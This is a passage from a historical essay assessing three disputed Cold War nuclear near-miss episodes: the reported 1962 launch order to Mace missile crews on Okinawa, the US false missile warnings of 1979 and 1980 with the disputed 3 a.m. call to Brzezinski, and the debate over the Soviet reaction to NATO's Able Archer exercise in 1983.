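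The claim depends most on the coded message. Croce told Mindling that the crews "never received mid-shift codes", only altitude settings for the missiles. If that was also true in 1962, the order could not have arrived in the way Bordne describes. But Croce arrived more than two years after the crisis, and procedures may have changed by then. Horn, who was at Bolo Point during the crisis, expected a launch order by telephone, not at the end of a weather report. A crew checklist from 1962 would settle whether crews received mid-shift codes at the time.

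Mindling found that only Strategic Air Command, which controlled long-range bombers and missiles, went to DEFCON 2. The Mace crews belonged to a separate command, Pacific Air Forces, and he found no record that it reached that alert level. Havemann also remembers DEFCON 2, but both men who remember it could have picked up a well-known fact about the crisis. An error about the alert level would not by itself weaken the claim, because Bassett would have had even more reason to doubt a launch order at a lower level.

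Mindling's other, more serious point about the alert level is that Mace missiles were always on alert and the DEFCON level had no bearing on a launch, which would remove Bassett's main reason for waiting. Mindling also recalls that Bordne once argued that the crews must have been at DEFCON 1 because they had received a launch order. In the 2015 version, Bassett distrusts the order because the crews were not at DEFCON 1. If Bordne did reverse himself, he changed a central part of the story. But Mindling's summary is confusing because he also describes Bordne as insisting on DEFCON 2, and he doesn't quote the emails.

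**The pouch and keys.** Croce remembered no pouches or launch keys and said keys belonged to a different missile, the Minuteman. He did remember keys to a locked bookcase that held the cards for checking a launch order. But Perkins had used two pouches and two launch keys on another tactical missile, and Horn told Mitchell about a "sealed canvas bag" of countdown instructions at Bolo Point. Horn, unlike Croce, was there in 1962, so the pouch is plausible. If Bordne is wrong about the keys, he may have mixed up two systems after fifty years.

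Croce said that crews received target coordinates only as settings and never knew which places they referred to. In 2012 Bordne asked Mitchell to "just say" that crews were not told, which sounds as if he was protecting a secret. Horn said that crews guessed the targets were in China. Neither Croce's account nor Horn's contradicts Bordne's, in which the crew learned the targets only from the sealed pouch. The crew's surprise that most targets were outside the Soviet Union is harder to believe. The Mace could reach little of the country beyond the area around Vladivostok, and men who worked on it every day should have expected most of its targets to be elsewhere. If the target list is a false memory, Bassett loses his second reason for doubt and the story of the lieutenant with only Russian targets becomes doubtful too, but the order itself could still be real.

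Bordne said that men could push a partly opened launch door the rest of the way by hand. Mindling replies that the doors weighed 100 tons and calls opening them slightly "impossible". But he also explains that they had to be partly open before the jet engine could start, so his objection applies only to moving them by hand. If Bordne was wrong about the doors, there could still have been a launch order, but the error would hurt his credibility more than a mistake about keys, because he worked beside the doors on every shift.

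Bordne's figure of 32 missiles is right only if four sites were finished and each had eight armed missiles. Havemann told Mitchell that the site at Onna was incomplete, and that in an emergency his crew would have had to load the warheads and cover the launch doors with tarpaulins. The figure is therefore almost certainly too high, which reduces the scale of the event but does not show that it never happened.

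Bordne made other mistakes that have no direct bearing on the order. He repeated a story that three Mace B sites in Germany had been sabotaged. Mindling says Germany had only two such sites, neither operational until 1964, and documents that he and his co-author found traced the supposed sabotage to a contractor's error. Bordne said he had heard the story in briefings before his shifts. This suggests that he passes on what he was told without checking it, which is a reason for caution about everything he learned from Bassett, including the major's punishment.

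### What the records could show

In 2015, the National Security Archive requested Air Force records of the incident under the Freedom of Information Act. No result of that request appears to be public. The court-martial is the most promising lead, because a trial creates paperwork and few majors at Kadena probably lost their careers that winter, which would narrow the search. Bordne's diary could be even more useful. Ota reports that the memoir is based on a diary, but neither he nor Tovish quotes an entry. An entry from October 1962 that mentioned the order would be the first contemporaneous record of it.

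Some experts found the claim credible without such records. Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher on nuclear command, told the Bulletin that crews had received real launch orders by mistake on other occasions, and gave examples from 1967 and the early 1970s. In both examples the code check exposed the mistake, but in Bordne's account the order passed every check and was then repeated. Blair's examples therefore make it believable that a launch order was sent by mistake, but not that it got past all the safeguards.

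The launch order probably did not happen as Bordne describes it, although nobody has disproved it. The threat to shoot the lieutenant and the figure of 32 missiles are the least credible parts of his account. Mindling himself concedes that "something out of the normal routine may have occurred" on Bordne's shift. According to Tovish, Kadena had sometimes sent practice messages in which only the first part of the code matched, and had told the crews that these would stop during the crisis. If somebody sent one anyway, the crew would have had good reason to be frightened until Kadena explained it, but the incident would have been much further from a nuclear launch than the one Bordne describes. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would fit both his lasting memory of alarm and the absence of other witnesses.

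## False missile warnings in the United States in 1979 and 1980

American officials described the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 in memos written within days, whereas no record from 1962 has surfaced to support the reported launch order on Okinawa. On November 9, 1979, and again on June 3 and 6, 1980, displays at US command posts showed large numbers of Soviet missiles on their way. Nobody disputes that these alarms happened, but officials changed their explanations of them. The memos also don't confirm the most famous scene, in which President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser gets a 3 a.m. phone call and comes close to recommending a nuclear strike.

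### How a warning travelled

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated the June alarms, describes the warning system. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile. The two methods relied on different physical effects, so each was a check on the other. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. NORAD's computers analyzed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate center in Maryland.

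The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare that data with what NORAD's computers reported.

When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference call. The lowest level was a missile display conference, in which duty officers decided whether the signal was real. The next level, a threat assessment conference, brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces, including preparing airborne command posts for takeoff. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president.

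SAC's duty officer didn't have to wait for any of these calls and had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. A missile from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less, so crews that waited for certainty might not get their bombers off the ground in time.

### The radar alarm of October 3, 1979

At four in the morning on October 3, the Pentagon put Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a threat assessment conference. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had detected part of a rocket falling out of orbit and reported it with high confidence as a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. The duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have included Brzezinski, but decided against it because no second radar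 confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

Odom's memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left. Hart and Goldwater gave the alarm a single entry in a list. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) added Odom's account more than forty years later.

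### The test attack of November 9, 1979

Five weeks later, the displays showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the event in a report to Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on with a covering note in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct data did not match the displays. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

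NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. Accounts conflict about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown assured Carter that they had not, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews were put on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's account is the stronger evidence, since he wrote within two weeks and could ask SAC what it had done. But he had a reason to play the event down, because Carter had not heard about it at the time. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on the report, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately".

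The explanation of the cause changed too. Pentagon briefers first told reporters that a NORAD staff member had loaded an exercise tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD had been testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

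Brown nevertheless told Carter that a repeat was now impossible because a new rule barred staff from connecting the test computer without advance warning. David Aaron, Carter's deputy national security adviser, called Brown's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened.

As in Hawaii, the first explanation was one person's mistake. The later explanation raised the question of why anyone was testing software on a computer that could reach the live displays, which Senator Hart asked NORAD in December 1979. According to the National Security Archive, the briefers replied that NORAD had requested a separate test computer but the request had failed for lack of funds.

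Officials also played down how far the warning had gone. Sources told The New York Times that the alarm was "deemed insufficiently urgent to warrant notifying top Government or military officials". Nobody had told the president, but the alarm had reached the second-highest level of conference, and the president's command aircraft had taken off in response.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained on November 14 that, according to reports, neither Carter nor Brown had known about the alert. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as propaganda, and the official American reply called it "inaccurate and unacceptable". Carter's note shows that the complaint was accurate about him.

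### The random 2s of June 1980

The June alarms came from a different part of the system. NORAD sent a constant stream of messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A minicomputer that prepared them began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending.

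Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the sequence of events to President Carter on June 7 in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On May 28, the display at Strategic Air Command had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display at the alternate command center had briefly shown 9,000. NORAD began an investigation, but nobody raised an alert.

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then 200. Within two minutes SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down, but six minutes after the first warning the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After another six minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles. It then changed to 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already hit.

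Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference. According to the senators, the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered its usual precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. Brzezinski (1980) had forwarded a fact sheet on June 5 with a simpler account, in which the plane launched in response to the false indications themselves.

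The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later. A week afterwards, Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* that each June alarm had lasted about three minutes. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, wrote that officers took two or three minutes to recognize the warnings as false. Somebody may have reported this recognition time as the length of the whole alarm.

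Another false warning came on the afternoon of June 6. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the alternate center's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Odom reported the same day in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that NORAD quickly rejected the data and that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

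Brown told Carter that a program NORAD had installed to catch the error had failed to do so. Hart and Goldwater added in October that NORAD had returned its computers to their June 3 configuration to try to reproduce the fault. This helped cause another false alarm, on equipment that could still send bomber crews to their planes.

The Pentagon traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, but Brown had to tell Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive. There is strong evidence that the fault was in the minicomputer, because the false numbers came back when NORAD restored the same configuration and never appeared on NORAD's own screens, which bypassed the device. The evidence that the chip was responsible is weaker. Engineers settled on it after examining the circuit board, but a chip that only inserted 2s cannot explain the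 false counts of 9,000 missiles on May 28 or six on June 6.

NORAD could make its repairs without knowing which chip had failed. It changed the format of the test messages so that they no longer included a missile count, and added a screen that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving. SAC's duty officers got new instructions to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

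In private, Brown called the situation "very serious" and told Carter that the Pentagon should be "brutally honest internally" but make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity". He suggested telling the public that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action. Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, arguing that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problems alone. Hart and Goldwater, who were outside the Pentagon, still concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan later saw the alarms as symptoms of deeper flaws in the command system.

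### How many warnings reached each level

Hart and Goldwater also published the number of times the command posts held each kind of conference. Researchers who study near misses rarely have such counts. They usually have a few alarming stories and no record of the routine events around them.

| Level | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
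| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four threat assessment conferences were prompted by the alarms of October 3, November 9 and June 3. The other followed a real launch in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One of the missiles seemed able to reach an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that he joined the call within a minute and that it ended five minutes after it began, once the missiles' points of impact proved to be in Soviet territory.

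Researchers can use these counts to estimate how often a warning moved up a level. But the routine conferences include calls that officers held because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor, which means many of them were not false alarms. The senators also don't explain why there were more routine conferences in the first half of 1980 than in all of 1979.

A more serious gap concerns computer errors. Every routine conference followed a signal from a sensor or a change to one. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false signals from its computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. Yet false data inside NORAD's computer system caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. The counts are therefore least informative about the kind of fault that caused half of the most serious alarms.

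### The 3 a.m. phone call

Robert Gates, who worked on the National Security Council staff and later directed the CIA, told the famous story in his 1996 memoir, *From the Shadows*, having heard it from Brzezinski. In the passage the National Security Archive quotes, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning and reports about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knows Carter will have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asks for confirmation and tells Odom to make sure SAC is launching its planes. Odom calls back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski lets his wife sleep because he expects everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski intends to call the president, Odom calls a third time to say that other warning systems show no launches.

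The passage gives no date, but it attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November 9, 1979. The National Security Archive used that date in 2012, as did Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). But the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, when nobody would have had to wake Brzezinski. UPI (2019) removed the contradiction by changing the time of the alarm to 3 a.m.

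After the National Security Archive published more declassified documents in March 2020, an updated version of the article that Inter Press Service had carried, *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019), moved the call to June 3, 1980. It still attributed the false warning to the simulation software that had caused the November alarm, so it combined the date of one event with the cause of another.

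| Detail in Gates's story | October 3, 1979 | November 9, 1979 | June 3, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call at 3 a.m. | 4 a.m., to Odom | Mid-morning alarm | Alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. |
| 250 missiles, then 2,200 | One missile | More than 200 from submarines, as part of a mass attack | 2, then 200, then 2,020 |
| Exercise tapes as the cause | Falling rocket part | First official explanation | Faulty minicomputer |

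June 3 best fits the hour and the rising numbers, but the 2020 documents do not establish that Odom called Brzezinski that night. The National Security Archive quotes Odom on the Pentagon's conference call: "I monitored the call last night – eerie." This shows that Odom was on the conference call, but it does not mention Brzezinski or a call to wake him. If Odom was writing to Brzezinski, as he was in his other memos on these alarms, this would be a strange way to describe a night on which he had phoned Brzezinski three times.

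Odom's usual practice also counts against the story. After the October alarm he told Brzezinski that "we could have put you and the President on the line instantly", which means he had not. In March 1980 he again listened to the call himself and reported afterwards by memo. *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski's memo to Carter the day after the June 3 alarm, does not mention that anyone had woken him. This omission is weak evidence, because the memo was meant to answer Carter's technical questions and pass on a statement for Congress that could also serve as a press release if the incident leaked.

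The timing is another difficulty. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from the National Security Archive, the threat assessment conference began about 24 minutes after the first false display and lasted about eight minutes. If Odom joined only then, as he had in March, the command posts had already concluded that the data were false. Three calls, with the number of missiles rising between the first two, would have had to fit into those eight minutes. That is possible if someone read Odom the numbers on the screens without mentioning the doubts about them, but no memo from that week describes this.

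Brzezinski may have remembered a real call on June 3 and later attributed it to the better-known cause. He may also have merged several events, including Odom's fright in October, which Odom had described to him in writing. Gates wrote sixteen years after the last of these alarms, about a conversation in which Brzezinski recalled how he had felt in the middle of the night.

The doubt about the call also weakens the National Security Archive's 2012 suggestion that officials had misled The New York Times to hide the call to Brzezinski. If there was no call in November, they had none to hide, though their briefing still understated the alarm. The call is also the main evidence that a senior civilian believed any of these warnings, so without it the alarms look more like events that military duty officers contained. The alarms themselves are documented in memos, display readings and a Senate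 investigation, none of which relies on Gates. A White House telephone log for the early hours of June 3 would be the best test of his story.

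## The NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO, the Western military alliance, practiced ordering the use of nuclear weapons. In *Apocalypse Averted*, Kaplan (2021) wrote that top Soviet leaders took the exercise of November 1983 for the start of a real nuclear attack, and that Soviet crews loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft in response. This is the boldest account of the Soviet reaction. It concerns what leaders in Moscow believed, yet much of the evidence comes from Western files. American officials, by contrast, could describe the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 from their own records, because the alarms had sounded in their own command posts.

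Historians on both sides accept that Soviet air units went on alert, but they disagree about why, whether the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and whether anyone in the Soviet leadership was afraid.

### The exercise

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were already very bad. On September 1 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. In October the United States invaded Grenada. It was also about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, including the Pershing II, which the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, believed could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

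Able Archer was a command post exercise, in which staff exchanged messages and no troops maneuvered. The historian Simon Miles describes NATO's script in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). In the script, Soviet forces invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then cross into West Germany on November 4 under cover of chemical weapons. NATO responds with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, and with an all-out attack when those fail to stop the advance.

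The National Security Archive lists a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers among the features that could have alarmed Soviet observers. The airlift belonged to Autumn Forge, a much larger series of exercises that ended with Able Archer. Kaplan describes it as part of Able Archer itself, which makes Able Archer look more like preparation for a war. History News Network's 2013 article *1983* describes several European heads of state as taking part in the exercise. Miles found that no key British, American or NATO leader did, and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher's diary shows other meetings that week.

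The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise, from an official history published in 2021, reproduces a British summary of what was new in 1983. NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the exercise had begun with forces already at general alert, but this time messages moved them there in stages from normal readiness, though only on paper. To anyone listening, NATO would have appeared to be preparing for war.

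### From reassurance to alarm

American analysts first assessed the Soviet response while the exercise was going on. The National Intelligence Daily's *Air Units Alerted* (1983), a classified bulletin dated November 10, reported that Soviet air units in East Germany, including strike forces, had been on alert since November 2. The analysts called it unusual for strike units to be involved. But the alert seemed to be confined mainly to air units, so they concluded that Soviet commanders were using NATO's exercise to train their own forces.

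In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies reached a similar conclusion in a formal estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984). They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict", and they treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda against the new missiles. Their main argument was that a government expecting an attack would have alerted more than a few air units. This is a good argument against the idea that Moscow expected an attack, but a weaker one against the idea that Soviet commanders thought one possible, because they might then have taken limited precautions and hidden them to avoid provoking NATO. The analysts also conceded that they had been unable to examine in detail how the Soviets might have assessed recent NATO exercises.

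Others were less sure. According to the National Security Archive, William Casey, the director of central intelligence, told President Ronald Reagan that the high cost of some Soviet military measures suggested the Soviet fear might be genuine. Armstrong's *Soviet Union*, a draft British minute prepared for a ministers' meeting in April 1984 and released in 2013, refers to Soviet concern about a NATO surprise attack "mounted under cover of exercises".

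Part of the British concern came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. At the time he reported alarm in Moscow, and he gave a fuller account after escaping to Britain in 1985. His most important claim was that KGB headquarters had sent its stations a telegram on November 8 or 9 about an alert at American bases. He took the telegram to mean that Moscow feared the countdown to a nuclear first strike might have begun. The claim became public in 1988 in a journalist's book that cited no sources for it.

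Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise. When he retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency in January 1989, he sent several offices a memo complaining that nobody had properly examined the Soviet alert. One recipient was the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board carried out its own study, with more than 75 interviews, and finished it in February 1990.

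The board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It found that Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. Soviet air units suspended their other flights from November 4 to 10, probably to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat. The board also reported that helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. It thought at least some Soviet forces were preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike.

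These findings became public only in October 2015, and they are more cautious than many retellings. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise worried the Soviets but added that "the depth of that concern is difficult to gauge". When the National Security Archive quoted the sentence in 2025, it left out the second half.

### Operation RYaN and the Andropov speech

Gordievsky connected the alarm to RYaN, a KGB program to detect preparations for a Western surprise attack. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent stations in the West a directive with 20 tasks, such as finding out how much blood Western blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Headquarters warned in the directive that an attack might come "under the guise of maneuvers, training, etc."

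For years the evidence for RYaN's origins came largely from Gordievsky. The National Security Archive (2018) then published speeches from the KGB's files in Ukraine. In one, on May 25, 1981, Andropov, then head of the KGB, told officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's "preparations for a nuclear strike". Gordievsky and a coauthor had already described this speech in print, but the text from Ukraine was the first document to confirm that Andropov gave it.

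The speech shows that Gordievsky was well informed about the program, which makes him a more credible witness in general. But Andropov gave it two and a half years before Able Archer, so it can't confirm the telegram or show what anyone in Moscow thought of the exercise.

Accounts differ on how far RYaN had developed by November 1983, and both sides rely on the same conversation. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, discussed RYaN with his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf. Miles quotes Kryuchkov as saying that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken", and argues that RYaN was still a research project. It was meant to produce a computer system that would weigh hundreds of indicators, and the KGB did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. The National Security Archive instead quotes Kryuchkov as saying that some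 KGB officers abroad already had to report on the indicators every two weeks.

Both remarks can be accurate. Miles is right to reject accounts in which the computer system put Soviet missiles on alert, because the system was unfinished and could not have sounded an alarm. But officers abroad were already sending reports, and an alarming one could reach Moscow without a computer.

### The case for a war scare

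In *Countdown to declassification*, Nate Jones (2013) argued that Soviet intelligence was actively preparing for a possible surprise attack at the time of the exercise. Jones was then working at the National Security Archive, which has collected most of the documents supporting this view. He told History News Network the same year that documentation of Soviet war preparations was sparse. The case has since become stronger because the board's report and the Perroots memo describe the aircraft alerts, and the Archive has published warnings by Soviet leaders.

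The most senior of these came from Dmitry Ustinov, the defense minister. Eight days after the exercise ended, he wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* that it was getting harder to tell NATO's exercises from a real deployment "for aggression". The article shows that a member of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, knew about the exercises. It is weaker evidence of fear, since Ustinov was writing for the public during a campaign against the new American missiles. He also referred to Autumn Forge, which had 300,000 participants, and not specifically to Able Archer.

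A confidential source would be better, and the Archive found one in the February 1984 issue of the Soviet General Staff's journal. Colonel L. V. Levadov wrote that it had been difficult to tell NATO's training from "actual preparation of large-scale aggression", but he attributed this judgment to "Western military observers". The Archive suggested in 2018 that he might have used the attribution to disguise his own opinion, which is possible. When it quoted the sentence again in 2025, it replaced the attribution with an ellipsis, so readers could no longer see that the judgment might not have been his own.

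The Archive's best Soviet witness is Viktor Yesin, a general who worked on medium-range nuclear missiles at the headquarters of the Strategic Rocket Forces in 1983. In an interview published in 2018, he recalled that his forces went on combat alert, received updates on the exercise every six or eight hours, and never came close to a launch. He was highly confident that the chief of the General Staff was in a protected command post at the climax of the exercise. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, remembered the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period", with someone on duty every night.

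### The case against

Miles argues that the scare never happened. He builds on work by Vojtech Mastny, Mark Kramer and other historians who used archives in the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. He notes that the scholars who use these archives most tend to reject the near-miss story most firmly.

The East German military knew the exercise's script in advance, including the five days of limited nuclear use. Its analysts wrote that rehearsing nuclear war was "a function of the exercise's objectives" and did not reflect how NATO saw the international situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page in its report on Autumn Forge.

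Soviet officials gave similar accounts in later interviews. Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension in 1983 but said there was "never a 'war scare'". Gelii Batenin, another General Staff officer, said one reason for confidence was that Soviet listeners monitored an hourly test signal on the system NATO would use to order a nuclear strike, and believed they would recognize a real order. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came before the Politburo. Its meetings on November 15 and 24 dealt mostly with domestic matters, although it had held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down.

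The National Security Archive replies that Andropov was seriously ill and made the key decisions with advisers at his hospital bedside, not in formal meetings. Miles answers that Andropov's security detail recalled no emergency visits during the exercise. The Archive also points out that the Soviets generally knew the exercise as Autumn Forge, which might explain why Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior General Staff officer in 1983, did not remember "Able Archer". The different name explains some of the silence in Soviet memoirs but not all of it, since Levadov's article used "Able Archer" three months after the exercise. Akhromeyev himself considered Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises, but said he had felt no immediate threat of war.

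Miles also relies on the timing of the alert. He writes that it ended on November 9, the day the script turned to nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would be unlikely to relax. But the American National Intelligence Daily reported on November 10 that the alert was due to last through the next day, and the board found that it was withdrawn by November 11. Elsewhere, Miles dates the nuclear part of the script from November 7. The National Intelligence Daily is the better source for when the alert ended because analysts wrote it while the alert was still on.

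Both sides have shortened quotations in ways that help their case. Miles quotes Yesin as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and was not planning a nuclear strike. In the Archive's version, Yesin adds that "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a strike. Miles also quotes Andropov telling the East German security minister in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. The Archive's translation includes Andropov's next sentence, "Maybe I am wrong."

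Yesin's full statement is probably the best guide to the military's view. Officers mostly believed they were watching an exercise and took precautions in case they were wrong. That account fits the limited alert, the extra reconnaissance flights and the later testimony that nobody expected war. It also fits the Archive's concession that there is "no evidence of an 'imminent' Soviet launch".

### Were nuclear weapons loaded?

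*End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989) became public in February 2021, in an appendix to the State Department's history. The memo revived the argument because it gave details about the aircraft. It drew on two reports by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

The first, from November 4, 1983, covered East Germany. Commanders there had ordered each fighter-bomber regiment to arm one squadron and have it ready to take off within 30 minutes to "destroy first-line enemy targets". Perroots calculated that the order would have covered at least 108 aircraft if it applied equally to every regiment. Each aircraft was also supposed to carry a radar-jamming pod. One squadron, at Neuruppin, asked to leave the pods off because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, and apparently got permission. Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron was loading weapons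 it had never loaded before, "i.e., a warload".

This part of the memo does not use the word "nuclear", which appears instead in the description of the agency's other report, from December 2, 1983, about the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland. All of that army's units were on alert, and the alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

Jones and Hoffman (2021), in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets*, combined the two, writing that the Soviets had put fighter-bombers "loaded with nuclear bombs" on alert in East Germany. Kaplan gave a similar account but linked the loaded bombs to the order in Poland. The headline of The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO Exercise Led to the Soviets Arming 100 Jets* states Perroots's conditional estimate as fact. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, objected that the memo does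 not prove that any aircraft carried nuclear weapons. But he also misdescribed the memo when he wrote that people had read the nuclear claim into a passage about aircraft with the jamming pod mounted. The analysts' inference depended on a squadron leaving the pod off. He didn't address the sentence about nuclear preparations in Poland.

| Account | East Germany | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Perroots, 1989 | One squadron per regiment to be armed; one squadron thought to have a "warload" | Preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons |
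| Jones and Hoffman, 2021 | Aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs | Covered by the same alert |
| Kaplan, 2021 | No separate claim | Crews loaded nuclear bombs onto several aircraft |
| The War Zone, 2021 | About 100 jets armed with nuclear bombs | On alert |
| Miles, 2021 | On alert, with no proof of nuclear weapons | On alert, with no proof of nuclear weapons |

Two details suggest that the load in East Germany may have been nuclear. The War Zone notes that a Soviet fighter-bomber regiment typically had three squadrons, one of which specialized in nuclear strikes, and the order called for one squadron per regiment. The board also referred to helicopters moving nuclear weapons. But an unfamiliar load of conventional bombs could also upset an aircraft's balance. Because the lines just before the board's list are censored, readers cannot tell which units received the nuclear weapons or whether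 anyone directly observed the transfer. The board also had access to the reports that Perroots used, so its list may not be independent of his memo.

Soviet units in Poland probably made some preparation to use nuclear weapons, which could have been anything from checking equipment to loading bombs onto aircraft. No document published so far records anyone loading a nuclear weapon onto an aircraft in either country. The intercepted messages would probably settle this, but only descriptions of them are public.

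### Circular support

Miles argues that the accounts of a war scare support one another circularly, because most of them go back to Gordievsky. Gordievsky told his story to his British handlers, to the journalist who published it in 1988, and in his own books. A CIA historian relied on those publications, and later writers cited both the historian and the books, so all of these accounts count as one witness. No copy of the telegram has turned up, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time did not remember seeing one. The board also described the telegram, but it gave the same uncertain date as Gordievsky, "8 or 9 November", which suggests that it was repeating him.

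Miles extends this argument to Perroots. He thinks Perroots changed his mind about the exercise because of Gordievsky's story, not because of new information about what Soviet forces had done. If Miles is right, the memo would add little to Gordievsky's story, and the board's report, which the memo prompted, would add little to either.

The dates in the memo contradict this. On November 5, 1983, Perroots saw the report on East Germany and advised his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was "insufficient evidence" to raise the alert level of American forces. In December he learned about the nuclear preparations in Poland, and wrote that the two reports together made "a much more ominous picture". He then spent six months, by his own account, "on a soapbox" about Able Archer, and suggested moving the exercise away from the Soviet holiday on November 7. Gordievsky's reports reached him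 only in the fall of 1985. Jones and Hoffman also attribute his change of view to the later intelligence.

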